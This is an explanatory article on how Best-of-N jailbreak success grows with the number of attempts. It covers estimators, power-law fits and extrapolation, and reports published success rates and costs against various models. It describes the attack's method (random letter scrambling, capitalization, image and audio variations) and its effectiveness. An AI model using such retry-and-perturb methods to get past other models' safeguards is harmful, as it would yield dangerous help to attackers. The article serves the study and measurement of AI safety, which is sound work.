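# How jailbreak success grows with the number of attempts, and how far the curve can be extrapolated

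## Attempts, budgets and success rates

A jailbreak is an input that gets a large language model to give harmful help that its developers trained it to refuse, such as help with making a weapon or running a fraud. Some jailbreaks are elaborate, but others are little more than the original request with its letters scrambled, or the same request sent again. Resending a request can work because a model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse one time and answer the next. Retrying is also easy to automate. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested an attack, called Best-of-N, that makes independent, randomly varied attempts until one succeeds or the budget runs out. With up to 10,000 attempts per request on the leading models of that year, the success rate climbed along a curve close to a power law.

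A jailbreak test needs a set of requests, each for one harmful task. Hughes and colleagues took 159 from HarmBench, a public collection. An attempt is one input sent to the model and one answer judged. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe it as a chain in which an attacker produces an input, the model answers, and a judge, which may be a program or a person, returns 1 if the answer counts as a success and 0 if it doesn't. Every step can involve chance, and the judge also makes mistakes, so a success rate describes the attacker, model and judge together, not the model alone. The budget is the number of attempts the attacker may make on each request. B is the budget a tester has actually tried, and N is the usually larger budget a real attacker might have.

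Researchers usually summarize such a test with the attack success rate (ASR), the fraction of requests on which the attacker succeeded. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name misleadingly suggests the fraction of attacks that succeed. The ASR depends on how many tries each request received. The paper's main example is a 2023 comparison on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, in which one attack scored 89% with 392 answers per request to choose from, and another scored 31% with one. If a single answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 answers will include at least one harmful answer 98% of the time, so the comparison could not show which attack was better.

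Retrying can matter even without a jailbreak technique. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to the small version of Llama 2. With one answer per request, their strictest automated judge counted no successes. With 100 answers per request, at an ordinary randomness setting, the same judge counted successes on half of the requests, and an informal manual check put the figure at about 42%. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and its level of safety is outdated, but the difference between the two scores is still relevant because it arose with no change to the model or the wording.

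### From one attempt to many

Call p the single-attempt success probability: the chance that one attempt on a given request succeeds. It differs from request to request. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all N fail is the product of N such factors, (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one success is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is very nearly 1 − e^(−pN), so it depends almost entirely on the product pN. An attacker who makes 1/p attempts succeeds about 63% of the time, whatever the value of p. Success is unlikely with far fewer attempts and close to certain with several times as many.

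ASR@N, the attack success rate at budget N, is the chance that a request is broken at least once in N attempts, averaged over all requests in the test set. This equals the expected share of requests broken at least once in N attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) derives the equivalence. The surviving share, 1 minus ASR@N, is the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts.

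Take a test set of only three requests, with p equal to 0.1, 0.001 and 0.00001.

| | N = 10 | N = 1,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request with p = 0.1 | 65.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Request with p = 0.001 | 1.0% | 63.2% | 100% |
| Request with p = 0.00001 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63.2% |
| ASR@N | 22.0% | 54.7% | 87.7% |
| Surviving share | 78.0% | 45.3% | 12.3% |

With a single attempt, the attack success rate (ASR) is 3.4%, and nearly all of that comes from the easiest request. By N = 1,000 attempts, the easiest request no longer affects the curve's growth, and by N = 100,000, the hardest request accounts for all the remaining failures. At large budgets, the curve depends on the hard tail, the requests whose per-attempt success probability p is close to zero, but these requests barely affect the single-attempt ASR.

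Putting the average p into the formula therefore does not give ASR@N. The average here is 0.034, which would give 29% at N = 10 and almost 100% at N = 1,000, but the true values are 22% and 55%. Test sets with the same average single-attempt success rate can have very different curves.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw this in real data when they sent 100 requests to two sizes of Llama 2 under 49 different settings for how the model picks its words, collecting 49 answers per request under each. The single-attempt ASR stayed near 20% for all but the most random settings, but the share of requests broken at least once in 49 answers rose as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered p for many requests but raised it from practically zero to a small value for others, and over 49 attempts the small increases outweigh the losses. For the same reason, the ranking of attacks can change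 with the number of attempts. In a test by Feng and colleagues on GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, random rewording of the kind used in Best-of-N did worse than a rival attack at one attempt but better by the fifteenth.

All of this assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays the same for each one. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption and notes that it excludes attackers who use earlier answers to choose later inputs. Best-of-N satisfies it fairly well because it varies its inputs at random and ignores earlier answers. The assumption also fails if the attack sends the same text every time and the model's settings allow no randomness, because every attempt then returns the same answer. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test dataset with this defect, which was hard to spot because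 every stored answer had really come from the model.

### Power laws and two ways to draw the curve

A quantity y follows a power law in N when y = aN^(−b), with a and b constant. Multiplying N by some factor then always multiplies y by the same amount, wherever on the curve one starts. With an exponent b of 0.3, ten times as many attempts cut y roughly in half, and this holds from 10 to 100 just as it does from 10,000 to 100,000. A larger b means a faster fall. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

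log y = log a − b log N

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −b. On log-log axes, where each equal step multiplies the value by ten, a power law is therefore straight, and a ruler is enough to extend it.

For a single request, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks by a constant factor with each added attempt. On log-log axes, this curve is almost flat until N approaches 1/p and then bends down more and more steeply. The average over a whole test set, however, is often close to a straight line.

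Papers differ in what they put on the vertical axis. Hughes and colleagues plot −log(ASR), using the natural logarithm, and fit a straight line to its logarithm. Feng and colleagues derive their law for 1 − ASR, the surviving share. If s is the surviving share, then

−log(ASR) = −log(1 − s) = s + s²/2 + s³/3 + …

and the two agree when s is small. At an ASR of 0.99 both are 0.010, and at 0.9 they are 0.105 and 0.100. At 0.4 they are 0.92 and 0.60, and at 0.05 they are 3.0 and 0.95.

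The difference matters when comparing exponents. If −log(ASR) follows a perfect power law with exponent b, the surviving share computed from the same data does not. Its slope on log-log axes is only about 0.61b where the ASR is 0.4. At an ASR of 0.9 the slope is 0.95b, and the distinction hardly matters. A reader who takes an exponent from a plot of −log(ASR) and applies it to the surviving share while the ASR is still low will predict that the share falls faster than it does.

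The constant a also changes meaning. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues fit −log(ASR) with a = 6.3 and b = 0.256, which gives a plausible ASR of about 0.2% at N = 1. With the same two values in a power law for the surviving share, 630% of the requests would survive the first attempt, and the share would stay above 100% until about 1,300 attempts, so a power law in the surviving share can only describe the later part of a curve.

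### Estimating the curve from recorded attempts

In practice nobody knows p. A tester has a record: n attempts on a request, of which c succeeded (n equals B if the tester spent the full budget on every request). The standard way to turn the record into an estimate comes from computer programming. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, wanted the chance that at least one of k programs written by a model would pass a set of checks, a measure called pass@k. It is the same quantity as ASR@N with a happier kind of success. Their estimator, in the notation used for attacks, is

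1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

where C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of N recorded attempts that contain no success. With 2 successes in 100 attempts and N = 10, it comes to 0.81, so the estimate is 19%. Averaging such estimates over the requests gives ASR@N.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true value. Chen and colleagues prove this with algebra, but a shorter argument also works. Any N of the recorded attempts are a fair run of N attempts, so they contain a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The average over all such selections therefore has the same expected value.

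The more obvious method, putting the observed rate c/n into 1 − (1 − p)^N, gives estimates that are too low on average. The error can be large. If p is 0.01 and n and N are both 100, the true chance of at least one success is 63%, but the estimates average 47%. This is mainly because more than a third of such tests have no successes and so give an estimate of zero. Tests with three or four successes give estimates that are too high, but not by enough to compensate, because no probability can exceed 100%.

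As Kazdan and colleagues stress, the estimator is undefined when N is larger than n, because one cannot select 1,000 different attempts from a record of 100. The curve is also less reliable than it looks just below n. At N = n, each request contributes 1 if any recorded attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. A request with no recorded success contributes 0 at every N, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that this does not make its true probability zero. For the hardest request in the table above, a test of 1,000 attempts would record no success 99 times out of 100, yet an attacker with 100,000 attempts would succeed more often than not. Estimating success rates for budgets beyond n requires an assumption about how p is distributed across requests, especially how many have p close to zero.

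Real records also do not always contain n attempts on every request. Hughes and colleagues stopped attempting each request after its first success, which saves money but makes the number of recorded attempts depend on their outcomes. They estimated their curves by repeatedly sampling the recorded attempts without replacement. Schaeffer and colleagues, who reused the data, acknowledge that calling the attempts independent was not fully correct. They consider the effect a second-order correction but suspect it caused some disagreement between their two methods of estimating the exponent.

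### Three questions behind one number

"What happens after 100 attempts?" can mean at least three things, and the three-request example gives a different answer to each.

A tester who makes 100 attempts on each request in a test set should expect to break 37% of the requests. This figure, ASR@100, is an average over the set, so it does not give the chance of breaking any particular request.

An attacker usually wants one particular thing. With 100 attempts, the chance of success is 0.1% if that thing is the hardest of the three requests and nearly 100% if it is the easiest. An ASR measured on other requests is evidence about this attacker's chances only to the extent that those requests resemble the attacker's own.

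The company that runs the model may instead ask whether any failure will occur in the whole deployment. Suppose that 100 queries arrive, each picked at random from the three requests and answered once. The chance of at least one harmful answer is then 97%. The average p is the right value for the formula here because every query is a new draw from the mix, and the easy requests account for most of the risk. At a larger scale, even a very low average can make a failure almost certain. With a single-attempt ASR of 0.01%, the chance of at least one failure in 100,000 harmful queries is above 99.99%.

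*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls this last quantity the aggregate risk and distinguishes it from the worst-query risk, which is the highest p among the queries that arrive. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the probability that at least one of n incoming queries has a p above some threshold. The model may still refuse such a query when it arrives.

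## The Best-of-N experiments

The claim that jailbreak success follows a power law comes from the Best-of-N study, which Hughes and colleagues released in December 2024 and presented a year later at the NeurIPS machine learning conference. They attacked some of the best models of 2024, which are now several generations old, so the success rates don't show how safe current systems are. Most later work still builds on the study's method and curve.

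For each attempt, the attack makes small random changes to the request. In text, it scrambles letters, capitalizes at random and occasionally alters a character, while keeping the result readable to a person. For models that accept images, it displays the request in a picture and varies the fonts, colors and layout. For audio, it varies the speed, pitch, volume and background noise of a spoken version. The attack stops working on a request when it first succeeds or reaches the limit, which was 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The attacker sees only the model's answers.

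The 159 requests exclude HarmBench's copyright tasks and those that need extra context. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the answers, and people then checked every one it flagged. An answer counted as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if incomplete. Hughes and colleagues also switched off an optional safety filter on Google's models, reasoning that an attacker would do the same.

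The researchers ran the attack once per model, then simulated 100 new runs by resampling the recorded attempts (bootstrapping). The curves show the average of these simulated runs, and the error bars show their spread.

This method probably somewhat overestimates success at small budgets, because each record ends at the first success. Suppose each attempt at a request has a 0.001 chance of success. The true chance of a success within 100 attempts is then 9.5%. But if the first success comes at attempt 200, the record contains one success in 200 attempts, and half of the simulated runs of 100 attempts will include it. The estimate averages about 28% over all possible positions of the first success. This bias is absent at the full budget, where the ASR is a plain count of broken requests.

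### Success rates and costs

Claude 3.5 Sonnet (an Anthropic model) gave a harmful answer to 1 of the 159 requests (0.6%) when each was sent once, unchanged. With 100 altered attempts per request, the ASR was 41%. With 10,000, it was 78% (124 requests) for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 89% for GPT-4o. The table gives the ASR for six models on text, with the cost of a run at N = 100.

| Model | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | Cost at N = 100 |
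|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 85.1% | 94.9% | $3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% | 84.8% | 92.5% | $13 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 74.4% | 88.7% | $9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2% | 62.7% | 78.0% | $14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.4% | 41.6% | 63.5% | $22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1% | 29.6% | 49.7% | $34 |

On the two Gemini models, each tenfold increase in attempts raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points. On the other models, the second tenfold increase added less than the first, partly because fewer requests were left to break. More than half of the requests that eventually broke on the Claude and GPT models did so within 100 attempts, compared with less than a third on Gemini.

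The costs include the judge, which accounted for 95% of the bill on the cheapest models, and they rise in proportion to the number of attempts. The full run on Sonnet cost about $1,350, a hundred times as much as the run at N = 100, but achieved slightly less than twice the ASR. An attacker who could afford only the smaller run would therefore still get much of the benefit.

Image attacks generally succeeded less often than text attacks. With 7,200 attempts, the ASR on GPT-4o was 56% for images and 87% for text. Audio results were less consistent. With the same number of attempts, Gemini 1.5 Pro was easier to break by voice (59%) than by text (48%).

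Requests that took many attempts on one model also tended to take many on the others. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts needed, and the correlations between rankings were typically 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 would mean identical order. Two repeat runs on GPT-4o mini gave correlations of 0.78 and 0.86, so the ranking varies somewhat even on the same model. The number of attempts needed for a given request often varied by several orders of magnitude between runs and models. A single first-success time is therefore poor evidence about that request's p, even though the average over 159 requests forms a smooth curve.

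### Varied inputs and plain resending

The rise from 0.6% to 78% on Sonnet reflects both more attempts and altered inputs. To separate the two effects, Hughes and colleagues also sent each unaltered request 500 times. After 500 attempts, altered inputs gave an ASR about 3.5 times as high as plain resending on Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and about 22 times as high on Sonnet. (The paper's text apparently swaps GPT-4o and Sonnet here. This paragraph follows the paper's cost table, which gives 66% for GPT-4o and 57% for Sonnet at 500 attempts.) Dividing 57% by 22 suggests that 500 plain attempts succeeded on only 2% or 3% of requests on Sonnet, so most of the rise depended on the alterations.

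How much an attacker gains from resending the same prompt unchanged evidently depends on the model. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, 100 unchanged attempts per request jailbroke the older Llama 2 on roughly 42% of requests.

Scrambling the letters of a request can help because some altered versions may succeed far more often than the plain wording. Each version has its own chance of success, and p for the attack is the average over all versions the attacker might generate. Suppose the plain wording succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, but one altered version in a thousand succeeds 30% of the time. Even if every other version always fails, p is 0.0003, which is 30 times the chance for the plain wording. Hughes and colleagues found no significant relationship between the alterations that worked and the content of the requests. They think the alterations help mainly by making the model's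 answers more varied.

Another test of this varied the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature 0 the model picks the most likely word each time, and sending the unaltered prompt 500 times barely raised the ASR on any text model except Gemini 1.5 Pro. The full attack with altered inputs still worked at temperature 0. Its ASR on text was only 0.7 percentage points lower than at temperature 1 on Claude 3 Opus, but 27.7 points lower on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A provider that removed the randomness from its model's answers would therefore stop most gains from resending the same prompt, but would not stop this attack.

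### Fitting the line

Hughes and colleagues describe the curves with the formula

−log(ASR) = aN^(−b)

and they fit it in a few steps. First they average the ASR over the 100 simulated runs, which gives one value for each N. They then take y = −log(ASR) and fit a straight line to log y against log N by ordinary linear regression. The slope is −b, and exponentiating the intercept gives a.

The researchers fitted the regression to values of N evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. If they had used every N from 1 to 7,200, 90% of the points would have been above 720, and the early part of the curve would have had little effect on the fit. They also dropped the first five points, where the ASR is low and based on few requests.

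The line fitted well for many models and for all three kinds of input. GPT-4o's curve bent slightly downward, so the attack did a little better at large N than a power law would predict. The curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flattened at large N, which the researchers attribute to answers that people later reclassified as harmless.

They report that b was similar for many models while a varied a lot. The b values are only roughly similar, ranging from 0.25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.47 for GPT-4o mini when calculated from the table's values at 100 and 10,000 attempts. Differences in a also lead to large differences in the number of attempts needed. If b is 0.28, a model with twice the a needs 2^(1/0.28), or about 12, times as many attempts to reach the same ASR.

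### Forecasts from 1,000 attempts

A correct prediction is stronger evidence than a good fit to data already collected, so Hughes and colleagues fitted the line to only the first 1,000 attempts and extended it to the full budget. The forecasts missed the final ASR by an average of 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio, and by 4.6 points overall. By comparison, assuming that the ASR stays the same after 1,000 attempts would give an average error of about 15 points for the six text models in the table.

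Forecasts were accurate for models with a low final ASR, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, but consistently too low for those with the highest final ASR. The forecast for GPT-4o was 5 points too low. Only 11% of requests had failed to jailbreak it by the end of the full run, but the forecast implied about 16%, nearly 1.5 times the true share.

The researchers attribute the low forecast to the hardest requests. Their simulated runs assign zero success probability to any request that didn't succeed in 1,000 attempts, although some of these would succeed with more attempts. The stopping rule may also have contributed. If it makes the estimates at small budgets too high, the fitted line is too flat and the forecast is too low.

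To correct the problem, the researchers gave each request that no attempt had broken a random probability of success, drawn from a range below the lowest one observed. They tuned the width of this range on a separate run with GPT-4o mini. The correction reduced the forecast error from 5.0 to 3.3 points for GPT-4o and from 3.3 to 0.9 for Sonnet. But it made the forecasts too high for both Gemini models on text, and with images they were too high by 32 points for Sonnet and 26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. An assumption about unbroken requests that works for one model can therefore fail badly for another.

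### Extending the line to a million attempts

Sonnet's results make a simple worked example. An ASR of 41.2% at 100 attempts gives −log(ASR) = 0.887, and 78.0% at 10,000 gives 0.249. A hundredfold increase in attempts therefore divided −log(ASR) by 3.57, and

b = log(3.57) / log(100) ≈ 0.28

The line through these two points gives 62.5% at 1,000 attempts, where the measured value is 62.7%. The agreement is close, but it only tests the line within the measured range.

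Another hundredfold increase, to one million attempts, would divide 0.249 by 3.57 again, giving 0.070. The predicted success rate is then e^(−0.070), or about 93%, though nobody measured that point. A run of that size would cost about $135,000 at the same price per attempt. On the same line, reaching 99% would take about a billion attempts per request.

For the 93% to be right, about 24 of the 35 requests that still failed after 10,000 attempts on Sonnet would have to succeed within the next 990,000. If p were practically zero for 20 of the 35, the ASR could never exceed 87%, yet the curve up to 10,000 attempts could look much the same.

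Hughes and colleagues write that the trend indicates the attack "may eventually jailbreak any target request". The formula can't be evidence for this, because aN^(−b) approaches zero as N grows for any positive b, so the ASR approaches 100% whatever the data. They left for future work whether the trend holds at much larger N, and whether the attack can avoid stopping early on false successes without human checking. They tested the narrower claim that the line predicts the average ASR on these requests over about one more order of magnitude in N, with an error of several percentage points.

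### Tests on newer models

Soon after the release, Hughes and colleagues reported in an online discussion that the attack's success rate on OpenAI's o1-mini reached 69.2% at 3,000 attempts, close to Sonnet's trajectory. o1-mini was an early reasoning model, a type that works through a problem before answering. The conference version of their paper adds the larger o1 to the systems the attack broke.

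Feng and colleagues used the same 159 requests and the same kind of text changes on GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model. At 1,000 attempts, they measured a success rate of 92.6% with one automated judge and 88.6% with another. GPT-4o mini had reached 85% with the same number of attempts, but people had checked the flagged answers, so the difference doesn't show that the newer model was weaker. It also gives no sign that the newer model was more resistant. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, went up to 10,000 attempts on small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, mostly by adding random noise to the model's internal representation of the input. Biroli disputes that the curve is a true power law. These open models also date from 2024.

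The evidence for leading models is less direct. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If p were 4.7% in every case, the last figure would be 99%, so here too some cases were much harder than others. However, this is a different attack, and three points are too few to establish a power law. VentureBeat noted that neither OpenAI's document on GPT-5.2 nor Google's on Gemini 3 showed how success changes over repeated attempts.

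Franco tested models from 2026 in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). The study's closest match to Best-of-N is six fixed disguises for a request, such as encodings and role-play, each tried once on 7,826 requests. The disguises succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. These rates are very low, but Sonnet's rate for a single plain request was also below 1%, and we can learn little from six tries per request about what 10,000 random variations would do.

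The price of an attack has risen too, at least by one measure. In July 2026, the research organization FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that it had found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol costing less than an estimated $14,000. This figure can't be compared directly with the $9 run on GPT-4o, because that run broke half of a mixed set of requests, while FAR.AI wanted reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. None of these tests provides a Best-of-N curve for a leading model of 2026.

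### The same curve for solved problems

A few months before Hughes and colleagues, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used the same formula in *Large Language Monkeys*. They gave language models many attempts at mathematics and programming problems, counted the share solved at least once, and modeled the logarithm of this share as a power of the number of attempts. On a sample of 128 problems from the MATH collection, a small Llama 3 model solved 82.9% within 100 attempts and 98.4% within 10,000. The two-point calculation used above for Sonnet gives b ≈ 0.54 for these results, about twice Sonnet's value.

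Their data on the mathematics problems are cleaner in one respect, because they made all 10,000 attempts on every problem and so avoided the bias that comes from stopping at the first success.

The fit was imperfect, and visibly poor for the small Llama 3 model on a set of formal proofs. Brown and colleagues also found cases where more attempts did not help. Eight models from the Pythia family, the largest with 12 billion parameters, solved none of the programming contest problems in 10,000 attempts each. On a set of school mathematics problems, a larger Llama 3 model never reached 100% because the answer key had one wrong entry, so correct solutions to that problem counted as failures. A test set of harmful requests could contain similar cases, which would keep the curve below 100%.

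As the number of attempts grows, the share of mathematics problems a model solves rises along the same kind of curve as the share of harmful requests on which a jailbreak succeeds, even though the model has no reason to refuse a mathematics problem. The curve's shape therefore doesn't need an explanation specific to safety training.

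## Why an average over requests follows a power law

For any single request, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. This falls exponentially as N grows. Schaeffer and colleagues investigated why the average over a test set falls much more slowly.

The difference is large for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After 100 attempts, 58.8% of the 159 requests remained unbroken. If every request had the same p, that p would be about 0.0053, and only 0.5% of the requests, less than one, would remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts. The actual number was about 59.

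Schaeffer and colleagues checked the exponential fall for each request separately. They used the Best-of-N records to estimate each request's success rate at every N, and plotted the negative logarithm of that rate. This quantity is close to (1 − p)^N at large N. The curves bent down more and more steeply, as expected from that formula, both for these requests and for 128 mathematics problems that the Pythia models had attempted.

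This check is weaker than it looks because the standard estimator gives a curve of roughly this shape for almost any record. The estimator uses only the number of attempts and the number of successes, not their order. If a record ends at its first success, after n attempts, the estimate at budget N is N/n, which reaches 100% at N = n whatever the true p is. A better reason to expect an exponential fall is that Best-of-N makes its attempts independently by design.

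### Averaging many exponentials

The explanation lies in how p varies from request to request. Let f(p) be the density of p across the test set, meaning that the area under f between two values is the share of requests with p in that range. The surviving share is the average of (1 − p)^N over this density:

surviving share = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp

At large N, most requests contribute almost nothing to this integral, because at least one attempt has almost certainly succeeded on any request with p well above 1/N. The share of requests not yet jailbroken is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/N. Since this threshold moves toward zero as N grows, how fast the share falls depends on how many requests have p close to zero.

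In the simplest case, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally common, so f(p) = 1 and

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1/(N + 1)

About 1% of requests have not been jailbroken after 100 attempts, and 0.1% have not been after 1,000. This share falls as a power law with an exponent of 1, although no single request follows a power law.

The power law comes entirely from the hardest 1% of these requests. Without them, p runs evenly from 0.01 to 1, and the share surviving 1,000 attempts is about one in 23 million instead of about one in a thousand. With further attempts, this smaller share falls exponentially.

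Other exponents need other densities, and a known identity gives the right one:

N^(−b) = (1/Γ(b)) ∫₀^∞ p^(b−1) e^(−pN) dp

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole, and Γ(b) is a constant here. The factor e^(−pN) is very nearly the chance that all N attempts fail on a request with small p. Weighting these exponentials by p^(b−1) and integrating over p therefore gives a power law in N. The identity follows from substituting u = pN, which turns the integral into N^(−b) times the integral of u^(b−1)e^(−u), and this last integral is the definition of Γ(b).

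### The two theorems

Schaeffer and colleagues prove a theorem in each direction. The first starts from the requests. Suppose that for p near zero the density is approximately

f(p) ≈ C p^(b−1)

where C and b are positive constants and the error shrinks faster than the main term. Then at large N

−log(ASR) ≈ surviving share ≈ C Γ(b) N^(−b)

The same b appears in both formulas, so the shape of the density near zero sets the exponent of the curve. C measures how many requests lie near zero and affects only the height of the curve.

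The proof splits the integral at a value of p somewhat above 1/N. Above the split, (1 − p)^N is too small to matter. Below it, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−pN) and f(p) is close to Cp^(b−1), so the integral reduces to the one in the identity above. The shape of f at larger values of p does not affect the result.

The second theorem is the converse. If −log(ASR) approaches AN^(−b) at large N, with A a positive constant, then the density f must approach (A/Γ(b))p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. This requires that f be reasonably smooth near zero and that no positive fraction of requests have p exactly zero, because attempts on those requests would never succeed and the share of unbroken requests would level off above zero.

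The theorem can also be stated in terms of counting requests. If f(p) is Cp^(b−1) near zero, the share of requests with p below some small value x is (C/b)x^b. Dividing x by 10 divides that share by 10^b. The surviving share at budget N equals the share of requests with p below 1/N multiplied by Γ(b + 1), which lies between 0.88 and 1 when b is between 0 and 1. With b = 0.3, for example, about half of the requests with p below 0.001 also have p below 0.0001, so about half of the requests that survive 1,000 attempts also survive 10,000.

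Both theorems describe a limit that real tests may not reach. Half of the requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro were still unbroken after 10,000 attempts, so the theorems don't explain why its line was already straight. The exponent of 0.256 fitted to that line also need not match the exponent of its hard tail. A real test set has a hardest request, and once the number of attempts is far above that request's 1/p, the share of requests still unbroken must fall exponentially.

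### A worked example

The Beta distribution is a standard family of densities on the range from 0 to 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and its density is proportional to

p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1)

Near zero the second factor is almost 1, so the first theorem gives an exponent of α. Take α = 0.4 and β = 4. The average p is 0.09, which is also the single-attempt ASR. The surviving share is

Γ(4.4) Γ(N + 4) / [Γ(4) Γ(N + 4.4)]

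which is close to 1.69N^(−0.4) at large N. It comes to 26.4% after 100 attempts, 10.6% after 1,000 and 4.2% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase divides it by about 2.5, which is 10^0.4.

The table shows which requests make up the survivors. All figures are percentages of the original test set.

| Single-attempt success probability | At the start | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
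|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.01 | 70.1% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 17.9% | 11.7% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 7.2% | 6.9% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Below 0.0001 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.6% | 3.7% |
| All requests | 100% | 26.4% | 10.6% | 4.2% |

After 100 attempts, the largest group of survivors has p between 0.001 and 0.01. After 10,000, almost 90% of survivors come from the hardest group, which made up less than 5% of the original set. A test with 100 attempts per request would record almost no successes in that group, so it would give very little direct information about the requests that determine the result at 10,000 attempts.

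The table also shows why the fall never speeds up. Each round of attempts removes the easier requests, so those that remain are harder on average. In this example, the average p among requests that survive N attempts is 0.4/(N + 4.4), or about 0.004 after 100 attempts and 0.0004 after 1,000. More generally, wherever the surviving share follows a power law, the next attempt on a randomly chosen survivor succeeds with probability about b/N.

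The example helps explain why Hughes and colleagues saw nearly straight lines at small budgets, where the theorems don't apply. Over the four tenfold steps from 1 to 10,000 attempts, the slope of −log(ASR) on log-log axes is 0.43, 0.47, 0.43 and 0.41, while the slope of the surviving share rises from 0.19 to 0.40. A plot of −log(ASR) can therefore look like a power law from the start, with an exponent slightly above that of the tail.

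Real requests were mostly harder than the ones in this example. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a distribution similar to the Beta fitted the estimated values of p well, but only after they added a parameter for the largest possible p. On most models that maximum was far below 1, such as 0.01 or 0.1. Multiplying every p in the example by 0.01 leaves b at 0.4, but reaching the same success rate then takes 100 times as many attempts. 26% of requests have still not succeeded after 10,000 attempts, rather than after 100.

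### Llama 3 8B and the missing tail

For one model in the Best-of-N data, Meta's small open model Llama 3 8B, −log(ASR) fell faster than any power law, although its individual requests behaved like those of the other models. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that the attack succeeded on every request within the budget, so the model had no group of requests with p far below 1/10,000. Without such a group, the average soon falls exponentially.

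The Beta example shows how strong this effect is. Without the 12% of requests with p below 0.001, 17% of requests survive 100 attempts, which is fairly similar to the share for the full set. After 1,000 attempts 1.4% survive, and after 10,000 about one in four million do, compared with 4.2% of the full set.

Hughes and colleagues, however, report an ASR of 94%, not 100%, and their curve flattens at large N once humans correct the judge's verdicts. The two accounts would be consistent if Schaeffer and colleagues used the uncorrected verdicts. The same recorded answers would then give a curve that falls faster than a power law with the uncorrected verdicts and levels off with the corrected ones.

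### Correlated attempts as an alternative

Power laws can also have causes other than differences between requests. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) modeled the mathematics and programming results of Brown and colleagues in two ways. The first used a Beta distribution of difficulty, as in the example above, and gave an exponent of about 0.35.

The second gave every task the same difficulty but let the attempts depend on one another. In this model, N attempts are worth only

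1 + 1/2^κ + 1/3^κ + … + 1/N^κ

independent ones, where κ sets how quickly extra attempts lose their value. If κ is 0, all attempts count in full. If κ is 1, the sum grows roughly like log N. The chance of failing every time is then (1 − p)^(log N), which equals N^(log(1 − p)), so even a single task follows a power law.

Both models matched the measured curves well, so the shape of an average curve can't show which one is right. Best-of-N makes its attempts independently, which favors the explanation based on differences between requests. Correlation between attempts could matter more for attacks in which later attempts closely resemble earlier ones, because repeating a failed approach adds less than trying a new one.

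### What the exponent describes

Because b depends on how p is distributed near zero, anything that changes this distribution can change b. The exponent therefore describes the combination of test set, attack, model and judge, not the model's safety alone.

The choice of requests can change b even if the model stays the same. Suppose a tester makes one pilot attempt on each request in the Beta example and keeps only the requests that break. A request with twice the p is twice as likely to be kept, so the new density is proportional to p × f(p) and b rises from 0.4 to 1.4. In a fresh test of 100 attempts per request, only 1.1% of the kept requests survive, compared with 26% of the full set. If the tester instead keeps only the requests that the model refused in the pilot, b stays at 0.4 and 29% survive the fresh test.

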